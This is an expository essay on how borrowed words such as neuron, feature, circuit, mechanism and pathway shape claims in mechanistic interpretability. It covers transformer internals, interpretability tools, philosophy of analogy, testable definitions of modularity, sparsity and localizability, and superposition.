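# What the words neuron, feature, circuit, mechanism and pathway assume in AI interpretability

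## The parts of a neural network and the borrowed words for them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by examining the calculations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers design the training process but not the method the trained network uses to solve a problem, and they almost never understand that method, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Researchers who try to work it out speak of neurons, features, circuits, mechanisms and pathways. They took these words from older fields, mostly biology and engineering, and gave them technical meanings, some more exact than others. Each word also has a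 connotation, which is whatever it suggests beyond its technical definition.

Defined terms and loose comparisons are hard to tell apart on the page. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports "a circuit in which small sets of neurons encode specific latent reasoning steps". Its background section defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the calculation behind a behaviour and specifies which numbers in the network count as neurons. It doesn't define "encode" or "reasoning step", though a newcomer might guess that "circuit" and "neurons" were the looser terms. Even a defined word keeps its connotations. An engineer can take an electrical circuit out of a machine and run it on a bench, but it takes experiments to find out whether the same can be done with a subgraph of a neural network.

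### Inside a transformer

Most of this research now concerns language models of a design called the transformer. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a prediction of the next one. One prompt will serve as the example throughout: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic, which completed it with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers wanted to know whether the network also did, or whether it had simply memorized some similar sentence. (They found evidence of two-step reasoning, with a shortcut operating alongside it.)

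The network begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and of tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part calculates something from the vector and adds the result back in:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

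This running sum is the residual stream. At the end, the network converts the sum at the last token into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that the layers "read" from and "write" to. A layer reads by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix, and writes by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Because each part's output is added to the stream, researchers can ask what any single part contributed to the total.

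Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token's position to another's. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head calculates how much weight to give to that token and each one before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. In the Dallas prompt, the prediction comes from the position of the last word, "is", whose vector initially contains no information about Dallas, so some heads must move that information there.

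The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix brings the list back to its original length. A neuron is just one entry in the longer list, and its activation is the number it holds on a given token. It resembles a biological neuron in that it combines many inputs into one response.

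Researchers also use "activation" for a list of such numbers, which they treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space specifies a weighted sum of the numbers, which measures how far a given activation extends along that direction. A single neuron is then a direction that runs along one axis. Whether the axes are special depends on the place in the network. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. Nothing does this in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the network's behaviour. An MLP neuron is therefore at least a candidate for a natural part of the network, while a single number in the residual stream is not.

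### Five tools

Activations are easy to read off a computer, but it is hard to tell what they mean and whether they matter. The simplest approach is to train a probe, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that predicts some property of the input from the activations. A probe trained on many sentences about American cities, for example, might learn to pick out the ones about Texas. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and that the network may not use it.

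Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular part. Researchers set the part's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and observe how the output changes. If certain neurons carry the Texas step, ablating them should make "Austin" less likely. Researchers can also test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original behaviour that remains, on a scale where 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full network and 0 means it does no better than a network with every node ablated.

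In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose the first prompt names Dallas and the second names Oakland instead. If copying activations from the Oakland run into the Dallas run changes the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the copied activations carry something that determines the state. Lindsey and colleagues used a similar method. They suppressed a group of internal features they had labelled "Texas" and switched on a group labelled "California", which they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model output "Sacramento". They chose the labels by interpreting example texts, so it matters that they fixed the labels and groupings before measuring any effects.

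Steering pushes a network's activations in a chosen direction. A common method is to take the average activation on one set of prompts (about Californian cities, say), subtract the average on a contrasting set (about Texan cities), and add some multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the network runs. Some researchers rescale existing activations instead. Arora and colleagues rescaled the activation of a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta, on 50 questions like the Dallas one, and the top answer changed from the capital to the state in a majority of them. This is good evidence that the neuron influences the answer, but much weaker evidence about how the network arrives at it, because steering can change the answer through routes that the network doesn't ordinarily use.

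The last tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), exists because many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training minimizes

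(squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients)

where the coefficients determine how much of each direction goes into the sum, and a larger λ forces more of them to zero. The hope is that one dictionary direction will turn out to be active on text about Texas and on little else. Lindsey and colleagues found their "Texas" group with a related device, a cross-layer transcoder, which substitutes 30 million learned features for the model's MLP neurons. The substitute reproduces the original only approximately, and that is why they went back to Claude 3.5 Haiku itself for the suppression and swapping experiments.

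### Microscopes, cells and three claims

Several of these words got their present use in the field from one essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). It was written at OpenAI about InceptionV1, an image classifier with no attention heads or residual stream. *Zoom In* proposed studying the network as a biologist studies tissue, neuron by neuron and connection by connection, and compared the moment to the arrival of the microscope. In its account, the microscope improved existing zoology and also gave biologists new objects to study, around which a new discipline grew. The essay suggested that the study of neural networks might be at a similar, if more modest, turning point.

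The comparison went further than the instrument. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells:

1. The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organization in living things.
2. The cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms.
3. Cells form freely, much as crystals do.

Biologists kept the first two. The third was, in the essay's words, "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues concluded that it is worth stating a strong version of a belief even when it may turn out false, and they set out three claims of their own on Schwann's model:

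1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can rigorously study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

"Zoom In" calls its claims speculative and presents them "both as empirical claims about the nature of neural networks" and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. The distinction matters because the two kinds of claim fail under different conditions. If networks have no fundamental units, the empirical version of the first claim, that features are those units, is false. Looking for features could still be excellent advice, as long as it keeps turning up things that allow correct predictions. Readers who see the word "feature" in a later paper usually can't tell which version of the claim that paper accepts.

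The history of the cell is also a less reassuring precedent than it first appears, because seeing a part clearly is much easier than showing that the whole consists of such parts. Robert Hooke published drawings of cells in the 1660s, roughly 170 years before Schwann claimed that they are the unit of living things.

The essay's evidence for its three claims varied in strength. Its best case for the first was a family of neurons that detect curves, backed by seven kinds of argument. For example, images optimized to excite the neurons showed curves, and a version of the detector with every weight set by hand behaved much like the original. But the essay also reported a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For the second claim, it described a car detector assembled from detectors for windows above and wheels below. In the very next layer, though, the network spreads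 its response to cars over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of tidy components. The essay described its evidence for the third claim as anecdotal. That evidence was a couple of low-level features that recurred in several image networks. The essay suggested that circuits research could survive if the third claim were false, but less easily if the other two were.

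The essay deserves credit for stating how its claims could fail in a particular case. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change. This standard is demanding, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with cells.

The glossary at the end of *Zoom In* defines "feature" and "circuit" but has no entry for "mechanism" or "pathway". It defines a feature as a function that gives one number for each input, and notes that the features in the essay are directions, often individual neurons. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes are neurons or directions and whose edges are the weights between them. *Zoom In* credits systems biology for the term "circuit motif", which means a pattern that recurs across circuits. Although the glossary leaves out "pathway", the essay uses the word to explain how InceptionV1 recognizes dogs. Two mirrored pathways, one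 for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, inhibit each other over three layers before a later set of neurons responds to both. The essay also mentions in passing that more direct pathways bypass these two.

Later work has loosened some of the definitions. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, the nodes of a circuit may be entire attention or MLP layers, and the edges stand for "information flow or transformation", whereas in *Zoom In* they were weights. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits, among other things, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Some researchers now call the directions in an SAE's dictionary "latents" instead of features. "Mechanism" is defined even more loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs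 a Logic of Inference* (2026) applies it to whichever internal representations and computations an explanation refers to, so a single neuron could qualify. Barez and colleagues use it for an organization of activations, units or transformations that together produce a behaviour, which is closer to its meaning in the philosophy of science.

The biological comparison is also still in use, though with more hedging. Lindsey and colleagues again liken features to cells, but warn in a note that the analogy "shouldn't be taken too literally" because features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

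| Word | Field of origin | Technical definition | Connotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Neuroscience | One hidden unit of an MLP layer, whose output is a single number | A natural unit with a job of its own |
| Feature | Pattern recognition and the study of vision | A property of the input, or the internal direction said to represent it | An item on a fixed list of parts, there before anyone looks |
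| Circuit | Electrical engineering, by way of neuroscience | A subgraph of the network's computation, said to carry out one behaviour | A few connected parts that do the work and would run on their own |
| Mechanism | Engineering, then biology and the philosophy of science | Parts and activities organized so that together they produce a phenomenon | One correct account of how the thing works |
| Pathway | Anatomy and biochemistry | An ordered sequence of causal steps along which something flows | A route that information travels and that someone could block |

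## How a borrowed word makes a claim, and the three claims tested here

The connotations in the table are claims about neural networks, though people seldom state them as claims. A connotation may be true, but a reader can pick it up without seeing an argument for it. Herbert Simon wrote in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that an analogy can help or mislead, depending on whether the similarities behind it are "significant or superficial". Philosophers of science have since worked on how to distinguish the two kinds of similarity.

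### Positive, negative and neutral analogies

An analogy compares a source, which people already understand, with a target, which they want to understand. In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse analysed scientific analogies by setting the properties of source and target side by side. The positive analogy is what the two share. The negative analogy is where they differ. The neutral analogy is everything true of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces the terms to John Maynard Keynes, who introduced them in 1921. The borrowed words of interpretability divide up like this:

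| Word | Positive analogy | Negative analogy | Neutral analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Combines many inputs into one response | A brain cell fires in pulses over time; an MLP neuron outputs one number per token | Whether the unit has one job |
| Feature | A property that varies between inputs and helps to sort them | Engineers used to choose a program's features by hand; a network acquires its own in training | Whether the network has a fixed list of them |
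| Circuit | Connected parts that turn an input into an output | Electric current flows round a closed loop; a transformer's layers run in one direction | Whether the subgraph would run on its own |
| Mechanism | Parts whose joint activity produces a result | Somebody designed the parts of a clock; training set the network's weights | Whether only one account of it is correct |
| Pathway | Later steps depend on earlier ones | A nerve tract is a bundle of fibres; a transformer's layers all write to one shared stream | Whether blocking one stretch would stop the effect |

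The connotations all fall in the last column. A long list of known similarities doesn't make the unchecked ones likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. For swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same three logical rules as "is congruent with" does for line segments. Swans of the same colour also gather in groups, but that gives no reason to think that congruent line segments do.

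Hesse therefore required that, in the source, the known similarities be causally linked to the property someone wants to carry over. There must also be no strong reason to deny that the same link could hold in the target. An electrical circuit can run alone on a bench because its components affect one another almost entirely through the wires between them, which an engineer can remove along with the components. A transformer's parts instead read from a stream to which every earlier part has added something, so the reason an electrical circuit runs alone doesn't apply. A subgraph of the transformer might still run alone, but calling it a circuit is no reason to expect that.

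An analogy can hold in the simplest case and fail in more complex ones. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, which has one electron. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its neutral analogies turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron. This is a reason to be cautious about any connotation that researchers have confirmed only in small networks.

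### Metaphors that stand in for a definition

Although unchecked likenesses are unreliable, the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that scientists sometimes can't use literal words from the start. Boyd (1993), in *Metaphor and theory change*, takes up Max Black's view that a metaphor applies a whole system of associated ideas to its subject, instead of conveying a definite list of similarities. Boyd thought this openness could be useful. Scientists may have good reason to think that two things are alike in some important way before they know how. A "theory-constitutive" metaphor lets them name the new thing at that stage and discover its defining properties later through research.

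In *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, Cummiskey (1992) builds on Boyd's account and gives the example of describing human thought as "information processing". The term assumes that thinking resembles what a computer does in ways that matter to theory, but it doesn't specify those ways. Whether it refers to anything real depends on whether later research finds such resemblances.

Boyd's argument fits some interpretability words better than others. It isn't needed for "neuron", because "hidden unit" could replace that word in every technical sentence, and both names refer to an entry in a list of numbers, which exists whether or not the comparison with brains is accurate. The argument fits "feature", in the sense of a network's fundamental unit, much better, because researchers started looking for such units before anyone could say exactly what would count as one.

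That makes "feature" riskier too. Boyd held that when a theoretical metaphor proves to contain no real insight, its terms refer to nothing, as happened with "vital force". If networks have no fundamental units, "neuron" will lose a connotation, but "feature" in this sense will lose its subject. (People could go on using it for a property of the input.)

Cummiskey's discussion of heat shows that a term can keep producing good results without referring to anything. Scientists once explained heat as caloric, a subtle fluid that bodies contained and that could be neither created nor destroyed. The theory did well in experiments on heat transfer and supported a large body of work on melting, boiling and thermal expansion. Scientists later found that heat and work can be converted into each other, so heat is not a conserved substance. Cummiskey distinguishes a theory's success in accounting for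 phenomena from its success in discovering more about the nature of the thing it posits. Caloric theory accounted for many phenomena but had little success of the second kind. Similarly, a researcher running a steering experiment might correctly predict what happens when she adds a "feature" to the activations, even though that feature is not one of the network's parts.

### Calling it G0034

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI programmers were naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the parts would have. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". In his main example, quoted in Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034"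 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

Simon noted in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand* that AI researchers had borrowed from psychology since the field began, and that they probably used words like "thinking" more freely than experimental psychologists did. Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to "learning" and to the names of tests. When programs beat the human score on a widely used set of language tasks called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, they were described in headlines as outperforming people at understanding language. Mitchell grants that scientists may intend such terms as shorthand, but argues that the shorthand can still shape how experts think about their systems. That is plausible, but the evidence offered is a series of quotations, which can't show what the speakers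 would have believed if they had used plainer words.

McDermott's advice is easy to apply to interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues swapped "Texas" features for "California" ones and changed Claude's answer. If the two groups were called F1 and F2, the result would be just as striking, because the evidence is in the outputs. If a "circuit" were called "subgraph G0034", its measured faithfulness would stay the same, but readers would be less likely to think it could run on its own. Anything a reader would believe about the circuit but not about G0034, given the same evidence, comes from the name.

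Interpretability researchers have a better case for "circuit" than there was for "UNDERSTAND". A loop with that name might not understand anything, but a subgraph can meet the technical definition of a circuit. McDermott's charge therefore applies only to what "circuit" implies beyond that definition.

### Suggestive definitions

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe the same effect in ordinary technical writing. They use "suggestive definition" to mean coining a technical term that already has an evocative everyday meaning, which brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear" as names for training techniques, and "thought vectors" for lists of numbers. The stakes are higher in fairness research, where authors took "disparate impact" from a complex legal doctrine and used it for a simple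 equation about statistical parity. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that policymakers may conclude from such papers that it is easy to build ethical requirements into software.

Such a name is also hard to get rid of. Once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later authors must either keep it and pass on its connotation, or replace it and confuse readers who know the old word. Some researchers have replaced "features" with "latents" as the name for an SAE's directions, and their readers have to learn that papers using either word are about the same objects.

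Lipton and Steinhardt describe two related faults. One is using a term loosely when it has an exact meaning. "Deconvolution", for instance, used to mean reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, but came to mean a type of network layer that does something else. The other is using a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's name for a word that carries several meanings. Their example is "interpretability", and they point out that two papers can seem to discuss the same concept when their authors have different ones in mind. "Feature" and "mechanism" carry the same risk because both have many definitions in use.

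The paper is a polemic written for a workshop debate. Its authors include their own past work among the bad examples, say that they don't offer a balanced view, and only speculate that the faults are becoming more common. They don't want to ban evocative language, which they think can be a source of inspiration if it is properly qualified. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a method of training networks while randomly switching off units. That paper compares the method at length with sexual reproduction, but only in a section headed "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake the comparison for a result. *Zoom In* similarly labels its three claims speculative. But such a label only helps people who read that paper, and the words are used far more widely.

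### What an unchecked likeness is good for

The best defence of borrowed words is that the neutral analogy contains real similarities that nobody has thought to look for. Hesse wrote that a main function of an analogy is to suggest extensions of a theory, since people know more about the source than about the theory's subject (reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*). In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from its crooked path to its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, but nobody knew whether it also attracted lightning. Franklin concluded, "Let the experiment be made." Pointed metal does attract lightning, which is why buildings have lightning rods.

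The pharmacologist who discovered that meperidine relieves pain also relied on a similarity. In 1934, while testing it as a treatment for spasms, he saw that it made the tails of mice curve into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might relieve pain as morphine does, and trials on animals and then people confirmed this. Neither he nor Franklin could have met a strict version of Hesse's causal requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia uses Franklin's case to argue that the requirement is too narrow.

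Interpretability has its own successes of this sort. The comparison with neuroscience encouraged researchers to ask what individual units respond to, and in InceptionV1 they found curve detectors. Someone who thought of the network only as a large formula would have had less reason to examine single units.

Franklin's list made his hypothesis plausible, but "plausible" can mean either fairly probable or worth testing, a distinction drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia. An analogy can easily show that a claim is worth testing. It is much harder to show that the claim is probable, and a borrowed word alone almost never does.

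A false analogy can still be useful if people keep testing it. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the lines of the spectrum for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. The lines did not fit those patterns, which helped physicists learn that something new was going on, and quantum theory eventually explained the lines quite differently. A false analogy is more worrying when it never fails a test because the people who hold it collect only data that fit.

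Camp (2020), in *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry*, helps explain how that can happen. In this account, a metaphor frames how people think about a subject and presupposes a basic level of analysis, which determines what they notice and what they dismiss as noise. Researchers who take the neuron as their basic level will notice a unit that responds strongly to curves, but they could easily miss a pattern that spreads over ten thousand units and barely changes the activation of any one of them. Tools can build in a frame too. Researchers train an SAE to describe each activation with a few directions, so getting a few directions back is no evidence that the network has a fixed list of parts.

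### From connotation to proposition

Researchers can keep the benefit of a borrowed word without the risk by doing what Franklin did. They can write the connotation as a proposition, say what observation would refute it, and then look for that observation. For example, "this circuit does the work" becomes "a subgraph with at most 1% of the network's MLP neurons reproduces at least 90% of the behaviour on prompts that the researchers didn't use to find it". A subgraph that reproduces 90% of the behaviour on the prompts used to find it but only 40% on new ones would fail. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but researchers should choose them before they run the test, because otherwise almost any result can pass for "a few parts doing most of the work".

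Three claims recur in the connotations of the five words: the parts are separable (modularity), a few parts produce most of the effect (causal sparsity), and a function or piece of knowledge has an identifiable location (localizability). "Circuit" suggests all three. Researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others, so each needs its own definition.

### Modularity

Three writers have given the idea of separable parts different meanings. Simon's version is near-decomposability, and *Complex systems* (2011) quotes the two propositions in which he summed it up. Each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate. Simon thought formal organizations were the most obvious social example. A company's accountants deal with one another all day but need mostly totals from the sales department.

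In the philosopher James Woodward's version, a set of causal relationships is modular if an intervention can change the relationship that governs one part without changing those that govern the other parts. A factory and the power station that supplies it show how this differs from near-decomposability. The factory depends on the station only in aggregate, through the supply of current, so the two are nearly decomposable. If someone shuts the station down, the factory's machines stop, but they still obey the same laws as before, as Woodward's condition requires.

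Woodward's condition holds almost trivially in a neural network. If a researcher overwrites one neuron's incoming weights, every other neuron still applies its own formula to its inputs. But those inputs may be very different, and the network may start giving wrong answers to questions that had nothing to do with the neuron. So interpretability needs a stronger condition, which requires the other parts to keep performing their roles as well as applying their formulas.

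Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) makes a different claim, about what information a system can use. Fodor's mental modules are fast, automatic systems, such as those for vision, that each handle one kind of input and can't draw on what the person otherwise knows. For example, two lines of equal length with arrowheads pointing opposite ways look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. This doesn't imply that removing a module would be harmless, since a person who lost the visual module would also lose the ability to read.

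Biologists have connected some of these ideas. Callebaut (2007) links Simon's near-decomposability to a prediction about organisms, that development organized in a hierarchy produces bodily units that can change independently. But that is a prediction, and it would be pointless if the two properties were the same. For neural networks the proposition to test is this:

*For a stated division of the network's parts into groups, and a stated list of tasks, researchers can change or remove each group and disturb only the task that it serves.*

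If the tolerance is 1%, a group whose removal lowers performance on some other task by 5% refutes the proposition for that division. Other divisions might still satisfy it, so saying that a network "is modular" without specifying a division says very little. The division must also be one for which the proposition could be false. If all the parts are in a single group that serves every task, there is no other task for its removal to affect, so the proposition holds for any network.

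### Causal sparsity

Causal sparsity is easier to put into numbers. Let m(S) be the network's score on some behaviour when researchers ablate every part outside the set S. The faithfulness of S is

F(S) = (m(S) − m(no parts)) / (m(all parts) − m(no parts))

and the 90% share is

(number of parts in the smallest S for which F(S) is at least 0.9) / (number of parts in the network)

The claim is that this share is small, with "small" defined in advance. The ninety per cent threshold is only a convention, and a careful paper would report the share at several thresholds. The share also depends on the behaviour, the inputs, the ablation method and the basis, so a figure reported without them is hard to interpret.

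Confirming such a claim is much easier than refuting it. Finding a small set with high faithfulness on new inputs proves that one exists. To prove that none exists, a researcher would in principle have to try all the small sets, and a network of only 1,000 parts has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. In practice, researchers use approximate search methods. The smallest set they find puts an upper limit on the true share, and the better the search method, the more a failed search counts against sparsity.

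### Localizability

"Where is the fact that Dallas is in Texas?" can mean three things.

To claim that researchers can read a state at some place in a model is to predict that a probe on the activations there will identify the state on new prompts much better than chance. A probe that does no better than chance refutes the claim for that kind of probe. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016 to 2019, when it produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations.

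**Where researchers can change it.** The claim is that intervening at this place changes the network's answers about Dallas but not its answers about other cities. It fails if the other answers change too, or if rewording the question brings back the old answer.

To say that a network stores a fact in a particular place is to claim that the weights there supply the fact and that the rest of the network can't produce it without them. The claim fails if the network can still produce the fact after those weights are removed.

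The three can easily give different answers for a transformer. Activations exist only while the network is processing a text, so whatever it learned in training must be in the weights. Yet probes read activations, and most interventions change them. Since the residual stream is a running sum, what one layer adds stays in the total for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A probe might find "Texas" in a dozen layers after the one that supplied it, and swapping in "California" might work at many of them. Being able to read or change "Texas" at a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer supplied it.

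People who say that a piece of knowledge "sits" in part of a network usually mean that the network stores it there, and they usually have evidence that somebody read or changed it there.

### Four small examples

Simple arithmetic is enough to show that modularity, causal sparsity and localizability are independent of one another.

**A sum.** Let an output be y = a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two units and both equal 1, so that y = 2. Removing either unit halves the output, so it takes both to reach 90%. Now describe the same activations along two new axes, rotated by 45 degrees:

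u = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 = √2 and v = (a₁ − a₂)/√2 = 0

Since y = √2 × u, the direction u accounts for all of the output and v for none. The effect is spread over both units but concentrated in one of the two directions, and both descriptions are correct. With 1,000 units, each at 1, reaching 90% of the output would take 900 units but still only one direction.

The trick works for any output that is a weighted sum of activations, so "sparse in some basis" is a nearly empty claim about a single such output. The claim gains content when researchers fix the basis in advance, or when the same basis gives sparse results for many different tasks. The title of Arora and colleagues' paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, makes the necessary qualification by naming the basis.

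**A maximum.** Let y = max(a, b), with both units at 1, so that y = 1. Remove a, and y is still 1, because b is. Remove b instead, and again nothing changes. Remove both, and y falls to 0. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. (With y = a × b the opposite happens: removing either unit destroys the whole output, so the two effects add up to 200%.)

Keeping only one unit preserves all of y, so by the definition of sparsity above, the answer is one unit out of two. If sparsity were instead defined as the number of units one must remove to destroy 90% of the output, the answer would be two. "a", "b" and "either" are all defensible answers to where y comes from. Real networks sometimes behave like this, with later parts making up for one that a researcher has removed.

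A network can be perfectly modular without being sparse. In a hypothetical network of 2,000 units, 1,000 units each add 0.001 to the output for one task and do nothing else, and the other 1,000 do the same for a second task. Removing the first 1,000 abolishes the first task and leaves the second untouched, so the network is perfectly modular. It isn't sparse, because producing 90% of the output for either task takes 900 units, or 45% of the network. Each task has an identifiable place in the network, though that place takes up half of it.

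The share of units a task depends on varies with the size of the network. If the same thousand units were part of a network of a million, the 900 would be only 0.09% of it. That sounds very sparse, but the task would still depend on 900 separate contributions. Papers on sparsity should therefore report the number of parts as well as the share.

**A shared unit.** In a network of 1,000 units, a single unit h supplies the outputs of two tasks:

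y₁ = w₁ × h and y₂ = w₂ × h

The other 999 units contribute nothing to either task. Both tasks are then as sparse as possible, at one unit in a thousand, and easy to locate. But removing the unit that the first task depends on also destroys the second. An engineer who correctly found the one unit responsible for a dangerous ability could still do a lot of damage by deleting that unit.

In this case, we can separate the tasks by cutting a connection and keeping the unit. Setting w₁ to zero stops the network from performing the first task without affecting the second. The network is therefore separable if we count its weights as its parts, but not if we count its units.

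## Neuron: is the single unit a natural part?

Neuroscientists asked whether single units are natural parts long before anyone asked this about artificial networks. By the end of the nineteenth century, most anatomists accepted that the nervous system consists of separate cells rather than one continuous web, a view that became known as the neuron doctrine. The doctrine was about anatomy and did not explain what individual cells do.

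Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, simplified the nerve cell to a switch in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). The switch is on at each time step if enough of its excitatory inputs (the threshold) were on at the previous step and none of its inhibitory inputs were. A switch with two excitatory inputs computes "A and B" if its threshold is two and "A or B" if its threshold is one. In a network of such switches, every cell has a meaning, because its firing amounts to a proposition about what came before it. Artificial neurons descend from this switch but have adjustable weights and graded outputs.

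The physiologist Horace Barlow turned the idea into a claim about real brains in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), whose subtitle proposed "a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology". Barlow suggested that sensory systems represent a scene with as few active cells as possible. A high-level cell would stand for a pattern of events about as complex as the ones that words name, and faster firing would mean greater certainty that the pattern was present. He thought that representing a whole scene takes a combination of active cells, each of which means something by itself.

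Many neuroscientists now prefer populations of neurons to single neurons as the unit of explanation. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain*, Barack and Krakauer (2021) contrast a "Sherringtonian" view, which explains thinking by particular cells and the connections between them, with a "Hopfieldian" view, which explains it by populations. On the Hopfieldian view, the firing rates of many cells define a point in a space, and the brain computes by moving through that space or by mapping one space onto another. Barack and Krakauer think this view explains cognition better. It also gives no reason to expect a single cell to make sense on its own, since one cell's firing rate is only one of the point's coordinates.

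### What the unit shares with the cell

Like a nerve cell, an artificial neuron combines many inputs into one response and passes that response on to many other neurons. Training changes the strengths of the connections in a network, as experience does in a brain.

The list of differences is longer. A cell fires in pulses, and its branches do some calculating of their own. Most cells either excite all their targets or inhibit them all, whereas an artificial neuron can raise some numbers while lowering others. A cell also has a membrane, so a biologist can see where it ends without knowing what it does. An artificial neuron is set apart only by the nonlinear function, which acts on it separately. The case for calling it a natural part therefore rests on that function and on experiments.

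In many current language models, a neuron isn't even a single weighted sum. It multiplies two of them:

activation = s(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector from the residual stream, g and u are lists of learned weights, and s is a function that stays near zero when g · x is strongly negative and close to g · x when that is large. The first factor works as a gate. The second can be negative, so the activation can be too, unlike the firing rate of a biological neuron. Researchers call a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations its two "poles", and different kinds of input may produce each one.

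Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares the study of neural networks to neuroscience, while noting that people understand the arithmetic of each artificial neuron exactly. The comparison can't justify assuming, from the word "neuron", that each unit is a natural part with one job.

### The case against, up to 2023

The best-known evidence against that connotation was the InceptionV1 neuron from *Zoom In* that responded to both cats and cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, which is that one unit had come to respond to two unrelated features. As far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no property that the neuron was detecting.

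Superposition explains how that could happen and why training might favour it. Suppose a network has to keep track of three features with only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The activation is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the totals are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the readout is exact. If the first two are present, the activation is (½, √3/2) and the readouts are ½, ½ and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every readout is zero.

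Overlapping therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is present on half of all inputs, two or more occur together half the time, which makes the scheme useless.

If the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, the first neuron has an activation of 1 for f₁ and −½ for each of the others. The second has 0 for f₁ and about 0.87 and −0.87 for the other two. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would change what each neuron responds to without making the readout worse. If real networks work like this, the mixture of things that activates a neuron is an accident of training, and studying it reveals very little.

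*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, however, that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one explanation of it. A network with two features and two neurons has room to give each feature its own neuron, but it could still place the features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the features are orthogonal to each other.

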